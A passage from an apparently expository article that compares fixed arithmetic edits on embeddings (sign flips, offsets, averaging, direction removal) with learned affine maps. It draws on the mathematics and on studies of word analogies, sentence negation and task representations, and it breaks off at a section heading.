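# When Arithmetic on Embeddings Fails and Learned Mappings Succeed

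## Embeddings, operations on them, and how an operation can be tested

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. The part of the model that produces it is called the encoder. Search engines and recommendation systems work on embeddings instead of raw text or pixels, and people also edit embeddings directly. They multiply one by −1 to get the opposite meaning, add a vector to make a singular noun plural, or average several to summarize a document. Each of these operations works only if the encoder arranges meanings in space in a particular way, and often it doesn't. A function fitted to before-and-after examples often comes much closer to the intended result, even if it only multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a vector.

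### What an encoder produces

In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) describes the usual steps for embedding text. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. It then pools the token vectors into one, commonly by averaging them. Each encoder's vectors have a fixed length, however long the text is. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), that length is 768 numbers for BERT, an early encoder from Google, typically 1,536 for OpenAI's embedding models, and up to 3,072 for Google's Gemini. Some encoders embed other kinds of data, such as Google's AlphaEarth, which uses satellite observations to assign 64 numbers to a location on the ground. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*,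 Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) tested what arithmetic those numbers support.

Training places inputs with similar meanings near each other, but which inputs count as similar depends on the training task. Baidya notes that a model trained to put paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its answer. Such training also doesn't, by itself, determine where the negation of a sentence must go.

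The standard measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In practice, encoders use only part of this range, and which part depends on the encoder. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that sentence pairs human raters had scored as very dissimilar mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but between 0.6 and 1 for one family of encoders. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means very little without other cosines to compare it with.

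The downstream reader is whatever uses the vector next, such as a search index that returns the nearest stored items, a clustering step, a decoder that turns the vector back into an image, or the later layers of a network. It can be as crude as a single cosine threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a software guard that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing, but did so only if the cosine fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a clinical instruction left the cosine at 0.9608, so the guard raised no alarm. Embeddings can still carry some information about such reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups placed the paraphrase closer to the original in roughly 79 to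 90 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

### Fixed operations and what they assume

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen". The result suggested that a single vector could represent a relation between words, and that adding it to other words' vectors would apply the same relation to them.

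A fixed operation is an edit chosen in advance from an assumption of this sort about geometry. Four are common:

| Operation | What happens to the embedding v | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | v becomes −v | Opposite meanings lie on opposite sides of the origin |
| Adding an offset | v becomes v + r | The change moves every input by the same vector r |
| Averaging | v₁, …, vₙ become their mean | The midpoint stands for the whole group |
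| Removing a direction | v becomes v − (v · u)u, with u of length 1 | The property lies along u for every input, and nothing else worth keeping does |

The one advantage of the sign flip is that flipping twice returns the original, as a double negation should. But −v has the lowest possible cosine similarity to v, even though a sentence and its negation usually share their topic and nearly all their words.

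An offset is the difference between two embeddings, or the average of several such differences. Mikolov and colleagues explicitly assumed that all pairs of words in a given relation differ by the same constant vector. This is a strong assumption. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) defines an analogy more broadly, as any invertible transformation that maps the first member of every pair to the second, and adding a vector is a special case. Word vectors may have had an advantage here because some of their designers were trying to make such additions and subtractions more accurate, as in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013).

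Sentence encoders are a harder test. In *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, Barančíková and Bojar (2019) collected about 4,200 pairs of sentences that differed by a small edit, such as "man" replaced by "woman", and asked whether the same edit always changed the sentence vector in the same way. They combined the two vectors of each pair by subtraction, addition, multiplication or division, then clustered the results. Subtraction recovered the 60 kinds of edit far better than the other operations, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, against 0.25 for addition. Differences from the same edit therefore resemble one another, but this doesn't show that adding their average to a new sentence's vector gives a vector close to that of the edited sentence. Barančíková and Bojar also warn that the differences for ELMo, the encoder they studied most closely,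 may reflect little more than the swapped words, because they made its sentence vectors by averaging word vectors.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of encoders that match text with images, measured how constant the offset for negation is. It subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts and found an average cosine of 0.62 between pairs of these differences. The differences therefore share a direction, but a good deal of each is specific to its concept. If they were all equally long, adding their average to the embedding of "X" would still miss that of "not X" by about three fifths of the distance between the two.

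Averaging embeddings is so common that it is easy to forget it rests on an assumption. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) notes that averaging underlies a broad class of document embeddings, and *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) describes the mean of a document's sentence vectors as the single point that best summarizes where they lie. But averaging loses information. For example, averaging one fixed vector per word gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same embedding. When an encoder averages internally, its designers have trained the rest of the model with that step in place, but they haven't trained it for users who later average its finished outputs.

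Removing a direction is a familiar way to try to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) identifies a gender subspace (a small set of directions) and aims to make a word like "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she" while preserving the legitimate link between "man" and "father". Losing that link would be a collateral change, meaning a change in a property that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Every operation in the table can cause collateral changes.

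### The condition for success

Write h for the encoder, x for an input, T for the intended transformation (the change wanted in the input itself, such as negating a sentence) and f for the edit. The edit succeeds if

f(h(x)) ≈ h(T(x))

for inputs in general, and not only for the examples that inspired it. The right-hand side comes from making the change for real and encoding the result. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used this condition for images and gave a case where one can write the correct f down exactly. Their example is HOG, a hand-designed image descriptor that divides a picture into cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. Mirroring the picture swaps the left and right cells and, inside each cell, swaps each edge direction with its mirror image. The correct edit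 is a reshuffling of the list. It is linear, and neither a sign flip nor an offset would reproduce it.

If no two inputs share an embedding, some f always exists, because one could in principle recover x from h(x), apply T and encode the result. People usually want a simple f that works without recovering the input. But if the encoder gives two inputs the same vector and gives their transformed versions different vectors, no f can be right for both.

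Any score for f should be reported with the identity baseline, the score obtained by leaving the embedding unchanged. In Cao's example, nine encoders gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.97 between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its negation, and eight of the nine gave the negation a higher cosine than a close paraphrase. An edit that reached a cosine of 0.93 with the true negated sentence would therefore do no better than leaving the embedding unchanged, despite its high score. The sign flip would score between −0.93 and −0.97, because reversing a vector reverses the sign of its cosine with every other vector.

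The baseline can also show that a fitted map had almost no added error to correct. Lenc and Vedaldi studied AlexNet, an image classifier that mislabels 43 percent of its test images. Turning the images upside down raised the error to 75 percent, and a fitted map inserted after one of the network's layers lowered it to between 43 and 51 percent, depending on the layer. Mirroring the images left to right raised the error only to 44 percent, and a fitted map brought essentially no improvement.

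### Fitting the edit instead of assuming it

A learned map is a function fitted on example pairs to predict the embedding of a transformed input. Each pair consists of an input x and its transformed version T(x). After encoding both, one chooses the function that best predicts h(T(x)) from h(x), usually by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. Testing the function on pairs left out of the fitting shows whether it generalizes.

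Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, needed such a map for a practical reason. They wanted to represent a Reddit comment that disagreed with a post by the embedding of the post's negation, and they had no negated text to encode. So they took sentence pairs with known contradictions and fitted an affine map, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b:

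h(not S) ≈ A h(S) + b

They chose this simple form to limit overfitting. With 768-dimensional embeddings, it still has 590,592 parameters, or 769 for each output coordinate, and they fitted these on 18,000 pairs.

Most of the fixed operations are affine maps too. A sign flip sets A to minus the identity matrix and b to zero. An offset leaves A as the identity and sets b to r. Removing a direction uses the matrix I − uuᵀ. A learned map can also be linear, so it differs from these operations in that its numbers come from examples rather than from someone's assumption. Because all three operations are affine, none can have a smaller squared error on the training pairs than the affine map that best fits those pairs.

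That guarantee does not hold for new pairs. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps with about a million coefficients on 1,000 images, and plain least squares overfitted badly. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only reorders its HOG features, but least squares failed to recover even that reordering. A method restricted to a few nonzero coefficients per row recovered it without error. Nonlinear maps, such as small neural networks, can express edits that no single matrix can, but they need at least as much care to avoid overfitting.

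### Embeddings that are compared and activations that are used

An activation is the vector a network produces at one of its layers while processing an input, and later layers use it in their own computation. This difference between activations and embeddings in a search index matters when judging an edit. The index compares an embedding with other embeddings, so only its position relative to them matters. Later layers may respond strongly to a small component of an activation and not at all to a large one.

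Judging a map by the distance between its output and the true vector can then overstate or understate how well the map works in the network. In the deeper convolutional layers of AlexNet, Lenc and Vedaldi found that the maps that reproduced the activations most closely gave worse classification than maps fitted to the classifier's error. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the opposite. They trained networks to predict what happens next in small simulated worlds, and fitted a map from the simulator's state to the network's activations. In a world of moving discs, the map predicted the activations poorly, but when they wrote its output into the network, the network produced the correct next frame.

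Brodjian and colleagues also trained probes, small models that read a property out of an activation. The probes read the state of the world well in every network. The team also used the probes for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations as it runs. Pushing activations along the directions the probes had found worked in some networks and failed in others, so a property can be easy to read from an activation but hard to edit.

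### Kinds of test

Researchers have checked edits in several ways, which differ mainly in what they count as the right answer.

- Mathematical analysis can show under what conditions an operation must succeed or fail, usually for an idealized encoder.
- Comparison with the true vector h(T(x)) shows how far the edit misses and whether it beats the identity baseline.
- Nearest-neighbor search shows whether the edited vector lies closer to the right word or item than to its competitors.
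- Decoding an edited vector into an image lets people see what changed, including things that should have stayed put.
- Physical measurements can show target and collateral change in real units, as when Rahman and colleagues shifted a location's embedding along a rainfall direction, found the nearest real location and looked up its climate and terrain.
- Interventions in running models show whether the later layers respond to the edit as they would to a real change in the input.
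- Audits show whether a particular downstream reader can be trusted with the vectors it will actually receive.

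## What the mathematics says about fixed operations and learned maps

For an edit f to succeed, f(h(x)) must be close to h(T(x)), so f must act on embeddings as the transformation T acts on inputs. If T leaves some inputs unchanged, f must leave their embeddings unchanged, and if applying T twice restores the input, applying f twice must restore the embedding. Requirements like these rule out some fixed operations regardless of the encoder. Further algebra gives the least-squares map and shows where it stops helping.

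### Transformations that no offset can express

Adding a nonzero vector r moves every embedding by the same amount, so it cannot perform the many edits that should change only some of them. *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swapping gender, which should turn "king" into "queen" but leave "person" as it is.

A gender swap also undoes itself when applied twice, which makes it an involution, and negation is roughly one too. Adding a fixed nonzero vector r cannot do this, because adding it twice turns v into v + 2r. People get round this by adding the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" to male words and subtracting it from female ones, but as Ishibashi and colleagues point out, this requires knowing which kind of word each input is. Averaging the differences over many pairs does not remove that requirement, because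 a pair used in both directions contributes d and −d, which cancel.

More generally, the offset r with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the differences h(T(x)) − h(x), and the remaining error is their variance. For an involution with both directions equally common, the mean is zero, so the best offset leaves the embedding unchanged and performs exactly as well as the identity baseline.

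The same problem turned up in work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a head (h), a relation (r) and a tail (t), such as (Paris, capital of, France). The model TransE learns vectors for all three so that h + r ≈ t. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) uses the example of "spouse", which holds in both directions, so r equals both t − h and h − t and must be zero. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, add that training then pushes the vectors of the related people together. Their own model multiplies each coordinate, a complex number, by a complex number of absolute value 1. For a symmetric relation, each multiplier is +1 or −1, so the model changes the sign of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

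Adding a fixed vector r fails on longer cycles for the same reason. Twelve applications of "next month" lead from January back to January, so 12r = 0 and therefore r = 0. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) found that language models place the months around a circle. On a perfect circle, a rotation by 30 degrees gives the next month, and a rotation is a linear map.

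Adding a fixed vector r also fails for many-to-one relations. If France + r = Europe and Spain + r = Europe, then France and Spain must have the same vector. *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) derives this result for TransE. A linear map can represent such a relation because a matrix can map different vectors to the same one. But no function, learned or fixed, can return several answers for one input, as "a city in France" would require.

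Some relations don't break any such rule but still don't fit an offset. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) plots a coordinate of the first word in each pair against the same coordinate of the second. If an offset fits the relation, the points lie on a line of slope 1. They roughly do for superlatives, but not for a part-whole relation. A linear regression, which can use other slopes and mix coordinates, still performs quite well on the part-whole relation.

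All these arguments concern exact equality. A nearest-neighbor search can still return the right word when the computed vector differs from that word's vector, if the difference is small compared with the distances between candidates.

### Averaging shortens vectors

Take n vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosines average c. The length of their mean is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)c)

The average of a set of unit vectors has length 1 only if the vectors are identical. For two perpendicular vectors, the length is √0.5, or about 0.71. For a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors it is 0.1, and for a hundred whose pairwise cosines average 0.6 it is about 0.78.

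Many encoders scale every output to length 1. The mean of different embeddings is then shorter than 1, so the encoder never produces it. A search index that ranks by cosine similarity ignores length, but dot products, Euclidean distances and the later layers of a network generally depend on it. Rescaling the mean to length 1 removes the only sign of how much the averaged items differed, so a tight group and a scattered one can end up with the same vector.

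Averaging shortens offsets in the same way. In the image-text encoders described earlier, the differences between "X" and "not X" have an average cosine of 0.62, so their mean is about 0.79 times as long as a typical difference.

### A sentence with two coordinates

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, the first for topic and the second for polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies). An affirmative sentence has the embedding (3, 1), and its negation has the embedding (3, −1). The table gives the cosine between the edited vector and the correct one, first for negating the affirmative sentence and then for negating the negative one.

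| Edit | From (3, 1) to (3, −1) | From (3, −1) to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sign flip | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Add the offset (0, −2) | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Remove the polarity direction | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flip only the second coordinate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Flipping the vector's sign reverses the topic along with the polarity, and since the topic makes up most of the vector, the result is worse than leaving the vector unchanged. Adding the offset maps an affirmative sentence exactly to its negation, but it moves a negative sentence further from its affirmative version.

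Removing the polarity direction turns both sentences into (3, 0). This erases the difference between the original sentence and its negation, yet it still beats the identity baseline by a wide margin. An edit can therefore score well above the baseline without negating anything. A stricter test is whether the edited vector is closer to the negation than to the original sentence. Removing the polarity direction fails this test because (3, 0) is equally far from both.

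If negation reverses one component of a sentence's embedding and keeps the other, the reversed component makes up (1 − cosine)/2 of the embedding's squared length, where the cosine is between the sentence and its negation. Cao measured cosines of 0.93 to 0.97 for the polar bear sentence, so the reversed component would make up only 1.5 to 3.5 percent, and negation should leave almost all of the embedding unchanged.

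Flipping one coordinate is a reflection, and Ishibashi and colleagues tried reflections on real word vectors. Their formula reflects v in a flat "mirror" that passes through a point c and is perpendicular to a direction a:

v becomes v − 2 [((v − c) · a) / (a · a)] a

Reflecting twice returns v, and vectors on the mirror do not move, so the formula meets both requirements that an offset fails. But it requires every word to differ from its partner along the same direction a, and the midpoint of every pair to lie on the mirror. With GloVe vectors and one mirror per relation, the nearest word to the reflected vector was correct for 26 percent of capital-country test words and no antonyms. When a neural network selected a different mirror for each word, accuracy rose to 76 percent for capital-country words and 33.5 percent for antonyms, and at least 99 percent of unrelated words stayed in place.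 An unrestricted neural network did slightly better on antonyms, at 36.7 percent, but left only 1.2 percent of unrelated words in place.

### The least-squares map

The two-coordinate example gives topic and polarity an axis each. Real encoders need not be so tidy, so suppose only that an embedding is a sum v = t + p of a topic part and a polarity part, and that the embedding of the negation is v′ = t − p. Let both parts have mean zero and be uncorrelated with each other, and write T and P for their covariance matrices, which record how much each part varies in every direction. (In this derivation T is a covariance, not the transformation.)

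The aim is to find the matrix A that minimizes the average of ‖v′ − Av‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual condition for least squares:

A E[v vᵀ] = E[v′ vᵀ]

where E stands for the average over sentences. Because t and p are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish. On the left, E[(t + p)(t + p)ᵀ] = T + P, and on the right, E[(t − p)(t + p)ᵀ] = T − P. If T + P is invertible, then

A = (T − P)(T + P)⁻¹

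Suppose topic has variance s and polarity has variance q along a direction uncorrelated with the others. A multiplies the embedding's coordinate in that direction by (s − q)/(s + q). If only topic varies, the multiplier is 1 and A leaves the coordinate unchanged. If only polarity varies, the multiplier is −1 and A reverses the coordinate's sign. If both vary equally, the multiplier is 0 and A sets the coordinate to 0, because its original value doesn't help predict its new one.

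The fitted map's remaining squared error in that direction is 4sq/(s + q), compared with 4q for no edit and 4s for the sign flip. The fitted map's error is never larger than either of these, but it is sometimes only slightly smaller. With s = 9 and q = 1, the errors are 3.6 for the fitted map, 4 for no edit and 36 for the sign flip. The multiplier is 0.8, so the map shrinks the coordinate by a fifth without reversing its sign. A fitted map can therefore have the lowest squared error while doing very little negating.

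The map can work perfectly even when topic and polarity are not perpendicular. Suppose topic always lies along (1, 0) and polarity along (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The matrix with rows (1, −1.5) and (0, −1) keeps the first vector and reverses the second, and least squares finds it. A mirror reflection cannot do this, because it only keeps vectors perpendicular to the one it reverses. The map can no longer work perfectly when the topic and polarity parts can point the same way, because the same vector could then come from different combinations of the two. As the angle between them narrows, the entries of A grow and any noise in v has a larger effect.

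If the means are not zero, the fit adds the constant vector b = E[v′] − A E[v], which makes the map affine.

### Why a good fit can fail on new pairs

Sign flips, offsets, and leaving the embedding unchanged (A = I, b = 0) are all affine maps, so none of them can have a lower squared error than the least-squares affine fit on its training pairs. A fixed edit may still have a better average cosine, and it may also have a lower squared error if the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients.

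The first risk with a learned map is that it fits noise in the training pairs and so predicts new pairs poorly. An affine map on 768 coordinates can usually fit 769 training pairs perfectly even if the targets are random, because each output coordinate has 769 adjustable numbers. The problem shrinks gradually as pairs are added. For Gaussian inputs and independent errors, fitting d coordinates on n pairs multiplies the expected squared error on a new pair by about 1 + d/(n − d − 1). With the 18,000 pairs that Bayiz and colleagues used, this adds 4.5 percent to the error. With 1,000 pairs it multiplies the error by 4.3, while estimating a single offset from the same pairs adds only about 0.1 percent. With so few pairs, an offset can predict better than an affine map even if only the map can represent the true relation.

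The second danger is a direction that never varies in training, and more data of the same kind does not help with it. In the two-coordinate example, suppose every training pair goes from an affirmative sentence to a negative one, so the second coordinate always starts at 1 and ends at −1. Flipping the sign of that coordinate and subtracting 2 from it both fit the training pairs perfectly, but for a sentence that is already negative, the first gives 1 and the second gives −3.

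In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) ran a small test of this kind, in which models had to copy a number from 0 to 31, written as five binary digits, from input to output. They trained the models on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and tested them on odd ones. A plain linear layer had a mean squared error of 0.000008 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones, even though leaving the input unchanged would have given zero error. A layer that had to use the same weights at every digit position reached 0.00003 on the odd numbers. It could apply what it had learned at the other four positions to the last, which worked only because the constraint suited the task.

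### The best that any map can do

Nonlinear maps have a limit too. The function with the smallest average squared error is the conditional mean, which assigns to each embedding v the average of the correct outputs over all inputs that share that embedding:

f*(v) = E[h(T(x)) | h(x) = v]

For any other f, the average squared error is the error of f* plus the average squared distance between f and f*. A better method or more training pairs can reduce only the second term, because the first depends on what information the encoder has discarded.

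The word-averaging encoder gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same embedding. Replacing the biter with a cat turns them into "cat bites man" and "cat bites dog", which have different embeddings. If the two originals are equally common, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint of these embeddings, which is right for neither. If the correct embeddings have equal length, the midpoint is shorter than both, which is why maps fitted by squared error tend to produce short outputs. If all correct embeddings have length 1, rescaling the conditional mean (here the midpoint) gives the highest expected cosine, but the output still doesn't show whether the cat should bite the man or the dog.

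Two features can share a direction without any loss of information. Let topic be 3 or −3 and polarity 1 or −1, both along a single axis, with all four combinations equally likely. The possible embeddings are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and negation should swap 4 with 2 and −4 with −2. Each embedding has exactly one correct output, so a nonlinear map can make no errors. The best linear map multiplies by 0.8 and leaves a mean squared error of 3.6, as computed above. If topic and polarity instead follow Gaussian distributions with the same variances, the conditional mean is linear, and no nonlinear map can improve on 3.6. Whether a nonlinear map does better therefore depends on how the embeddings are distributed, and the curved arrangements found in some language model activations are one reason to expect that it sometimes does.

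### When word analogies are exactly linear

Given all these obstacles, it is surprising that king − man + woman ever came close to "queen". The explanation lies in how the word vectors were trained. Word2vec, one of the standard methods, learns a word vector w and a context vector c for each word. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that its usual training objective is at its optimum when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

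Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur near each other and how often they would by chance, log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]. The constant k is the number of random word pairs used as counterexamples for each real pair.

From this, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved an exact condition for vectors that satisfy the equation perfectly and whose context vectors span the whole space. The analogy is linear if and only if, for every word c in the vocabulary,

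p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

In other words, any word that is twice as common near "king" as near "queen" must also be twice as common near "man" as near "woman". To prove this, taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI, and the equation above turns those into dot products, so c · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0 for every context vector c. The context vectors span the space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and the two differences must be equal. Each step also works in reverse, so equal differences imply equal ratios.

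Real text satisfies the condition only approximately. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) splits the resulting error into interpretable parts. The first measures how far the pair {queen, man} is from being a paraphrase of {king, woman}, meaning that the same words occur around both pairs. The others measure the statistical dependence between the two words within each pair. The analogy is exact if these errors are all zero or cancel out. For a context word c, they sum to the logarithm of p(c | queen) p(c | man) / [p(c | king) p(c | woman)], which is zero exactly when the ratio condition holds. The constant log k drops out because there are two words on each side. It does not drop out when two word vectors are added to approximate a third, so word2vec vectors should be better suited to analogies than to plain sums.

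Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe a kind of language in which the condition would hold. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which words occur together. The attributes' effects on the co-occurrence probabilities then multiply, so their logarithms add. Vectors built from the PMI matrix become affine functions of the attribute list, and analogies hold exactly, however strong each attribute's effect is. Without the logarithm, products of attributes enter the vectors, and analogies are nearly perfect only under restrictive conditions. Vectors built from logarithms also solved more analogies on Wikipedia text than those built from the raw ratios.

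Mitchell and colleagues tested the role of the training objective more directly by changing word2vec so its predictions no longer depended linearly on the context vectors. Analogy accuracy fell from 53 to 41 percent with 200-dimensional vectors and from 51 to 32 percent with 400 dimensions. The altered model had twice as many parameters per word, but the original showed no such drop when its vectors grew from 200 to 400 dimensions.

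A parallelogram can also arise for a reason unrelated to word counts. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) gives an example of four people who differ in whether they write and whether they have published. If their vectors encode both features exactly in as few dimensions as possible, the vectors must form a parallelogram. They don't have to form one if they have an extra dimension, and trained embeddings do not encode features exactly in this sense.

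Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that is easier to check on real text. They define csPMI(x, y) as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) and show that, under stronger assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as their csPMI rises. If all pairs in a relation differ by the same vector, the two words in each pair are the same distance apart, so every pair must have the same csPMI. Across 14 relations on Wikipedia, analogy accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was 95.4 percent for common countries and their capitals but 9.2 percent for countries and their currencies. The typical country-capital pair occurred together 3,436 times, compared with 19 times for the typical country-currency pair. Rare pairs also have noisier vectors, so part of the accuracy gap may be due to rarity alone.

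Equal csPMI is necessary but not sufficient. Allen and Hospedales objected that four points whose opposite sides are equally long need not form a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The theorem also requires the four points to lie in a plane, but even then the sides can cross, as in a bow tie, in which case the two offsets have the same length but different directions.

Under the same stronger assumptions, rarer words get longer vectors, so the sum or average of "the" and "apple" points more toward "apple". Averaging therefore gives less weight to very common words without anyone having to set weights.

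These results apply to vectors that at least approximately reproduce PMI. They are not guaranteed to hold for encoders trained on other objectives, including most sentence encoders.

### Transforming one task into another

Vectors can also stand for tasks. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, trained networks that represent each task, such as playing a card game, as a vector of 512 numbers. A second network converts the vector into settings for the network that carries out the task. They asked whether editing the vector for a known task could produce a network that performs a related task it had never practiced. They called such an edit a meta-mapping.

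They proved that offsets cannot do this in general, using polynomials as the tasks. Suppose that adding the vector a to a polynomial's representation adds 1 to the polynomial, and that adding the vector m doubles it. Start from the polynomial x, represented by the vector v. Adding 1 and then doubling gives 2x + 2, while doubling and then adding 1 gives 2x + 1. Vectors can be added in any order, so both results have the same representation, v + a + m. Therefore, no encoder that gives different polynomials different vectors can represent both operations as offsets. The proof for doubling alone is even shorter. Doubling leaves the zero polynomial unchanged, so m must be zero, but then adding m would leave every other polynomial unchanged too.

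Affine maps avoid the contradiction because the order in which they are applied matters. If a polynomial is represented by a list of its coefficients, doubling it multiplies the whole list by 2, adding 1 changes only the constant term, and exchanging two variables reorders the list. Squaring is not affine in the coefficients, but Lampinen and McClelland sketch how it becomes linear if the list also contains the products of all pairs of coefficients. In their polynomial experiments, learned meta-mappings reached 89 percent of perfect performance on polynomials the network had never seen, compared with 4 percent with the representation left unchanged. They list three layers for the network that applied these maps, so the result does not show that an affine map would have been enough.

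The poker experiment comes closer to showing that. The network learned five simple card games in eight variations each, some of which rewarded losing, but it never practiced losing at poker. From the other four games, it learned a map from the vector for trying to win to the vector for trying to lose. The map, applied to the vector for poker, produced a player that earned 85 percent of what perfect play at losing would earn. A network given only a verbal description of the new task earned 2 percent, about the same as random betting. Human participants, who had learned only one game, earned 64 percent both before and after being told to lose. The network that applied the map had a single layer with no nonlinear step, so the map from winning to losing was affine.

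The proof about polynomials does not settle whether an offset could have done the same job. Losing on purpose at a game where the goal is to lose amounts to winning, so no single nonzero offset could work in both directions. But the argument does not rule out an offset that works only from winning to losing, and the comparison with verbal descriptions does not test this either.

Lampinen and McClelland also used a transformation that restores the original when applied twice. In small video games, the player had to collect objects of one color and avoid those of another, and the map swapped the good and bad colors. The map was trained on four pairs of colors and then tested on red and blue, which the network had encountered only with red as the good color. Using the edited representation, the network earned 88 percent of the best possible reward, while a network given only a verbal description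 scored −93 percent because it kept collecting the wrong color.

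## Predicting a known target vector: negated sentences and unseen words

The most direct way to test an edit to an embedding is to make the same change in the text, encode the result and compare that vector with the edited one. For negation, this means writing a sentence such as "A couple is not walking together" and embedding it. A similar test for word vectors is to hide a word's vector and try to rebuild it from sentences that use the word. In these tests, learned maps have usually come closer to the target than simple arithmetic. It is less clear how much of that closeness comes from the map, because some of the studies omit the identity baseline, which uses the input vector unchanged.

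### Where a negation should go

Flipping the sign assumes that a negation lies directly opposite the original, at a cosine of −1. In 2003, Dominic Widdows and Stanley Peters proposed placing it at a right angle instead, at a cosine of 0. For a search such as "jaguar NOT car", their method removes the direction of "car" from the vector for "jaguar".

Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, explains why this is unsatisfactory for a single word. The vectors at right angles to "dog" fill a space with only one dimension fewer than the whole, and there is no reason to choose any one of them as "not dog". A word would then be a vector, but its negation would be a space. Lewis avoids this mismatch by representing words as matrices. In the simplest case, "dog" is ddᵀ, where d is a unit vector, and "not dog" is I − ddᵀ. Negating twice restores the original,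 since I − (I − ddᵀ) = ddᵀ. This method doesn't help with a search index that stores one vector per text.

*"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2013) rejected the right angle for a different reason. Something that is not red still has a color, so "not red" should stay close to the other colors. The paper proposed splitting a word's vector into a domain part (color) and a value part (red). Negation keeps the domain and multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1. The value shrinks because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". A second negation multiplies it by −μ again, so "not not bad" still means bad, but less strongly than "bad" does.

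This is a linear map, but Hermann and colleagues showed that a simplified version of a model by Richard Socher and colleagues cannot produce it. In that version, each word has a vector for its content and a matrix for its effect on other words, and a phrase's matrix is the sum of its words' matrices. The matrix for "not" would have to reverse values, but it would also have to be zero so that "not red" affects other words exactly as "red" does.

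Measured embeddings fit the domain-and-value picture best. Cao inserted or deleted negations in thousands of sentences. For all eight recent encoders in the comparison, the cosines between the original and altered sentences were between 0.6 and 1. In 99 percent of cases, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a sentence that human raters scored as very dissimilar. It was closer to its negation than to a good paraphrase about 23 percent of the time.

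### An affine map for the negation of a Reddit post

Bayiz and colleagues wanted to group Reddit users by the opinions in their comments, but comments often make little sense without the post above them. For example, "valid point though" appeared under a post about China's economy overtaking that of the United States, and "Completely valid point" under one about Donald Trump and James Comey, so nearly identical wording expressed unrelated opinions. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify each comment as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral, and derived its embedding from the post's title. They assigned the title's embedding to comments that agreed, and a predicted embedding of the title's negation to comments that disagreed.

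Bayiz and colleagues trained the map on 10,000 triplets from *Jina Embeddings* (Günther, Milliken and colleagues, 2023). Each triplet has an anchor sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. They treated the last two as negations of each other and used each pair in both directions, so that the map would also learn to negate negative sentences. This gave 18,000 pairs for fitting and 2,000 for validation. Because both directions were equally common, no offset on its own could have helped.

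They fitted the affine map by least squares, which took five and a half minutes on one graphics processor. On the validation pairs, its output had an average cosine of 0.79 with the true negation, compared with −0.12 for flipping the sign of the input vector. They noted that an ideal negation map would be its own inverse but did not require this, because an unconstrained map can be more accurate.

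### Does the map beat no edit?

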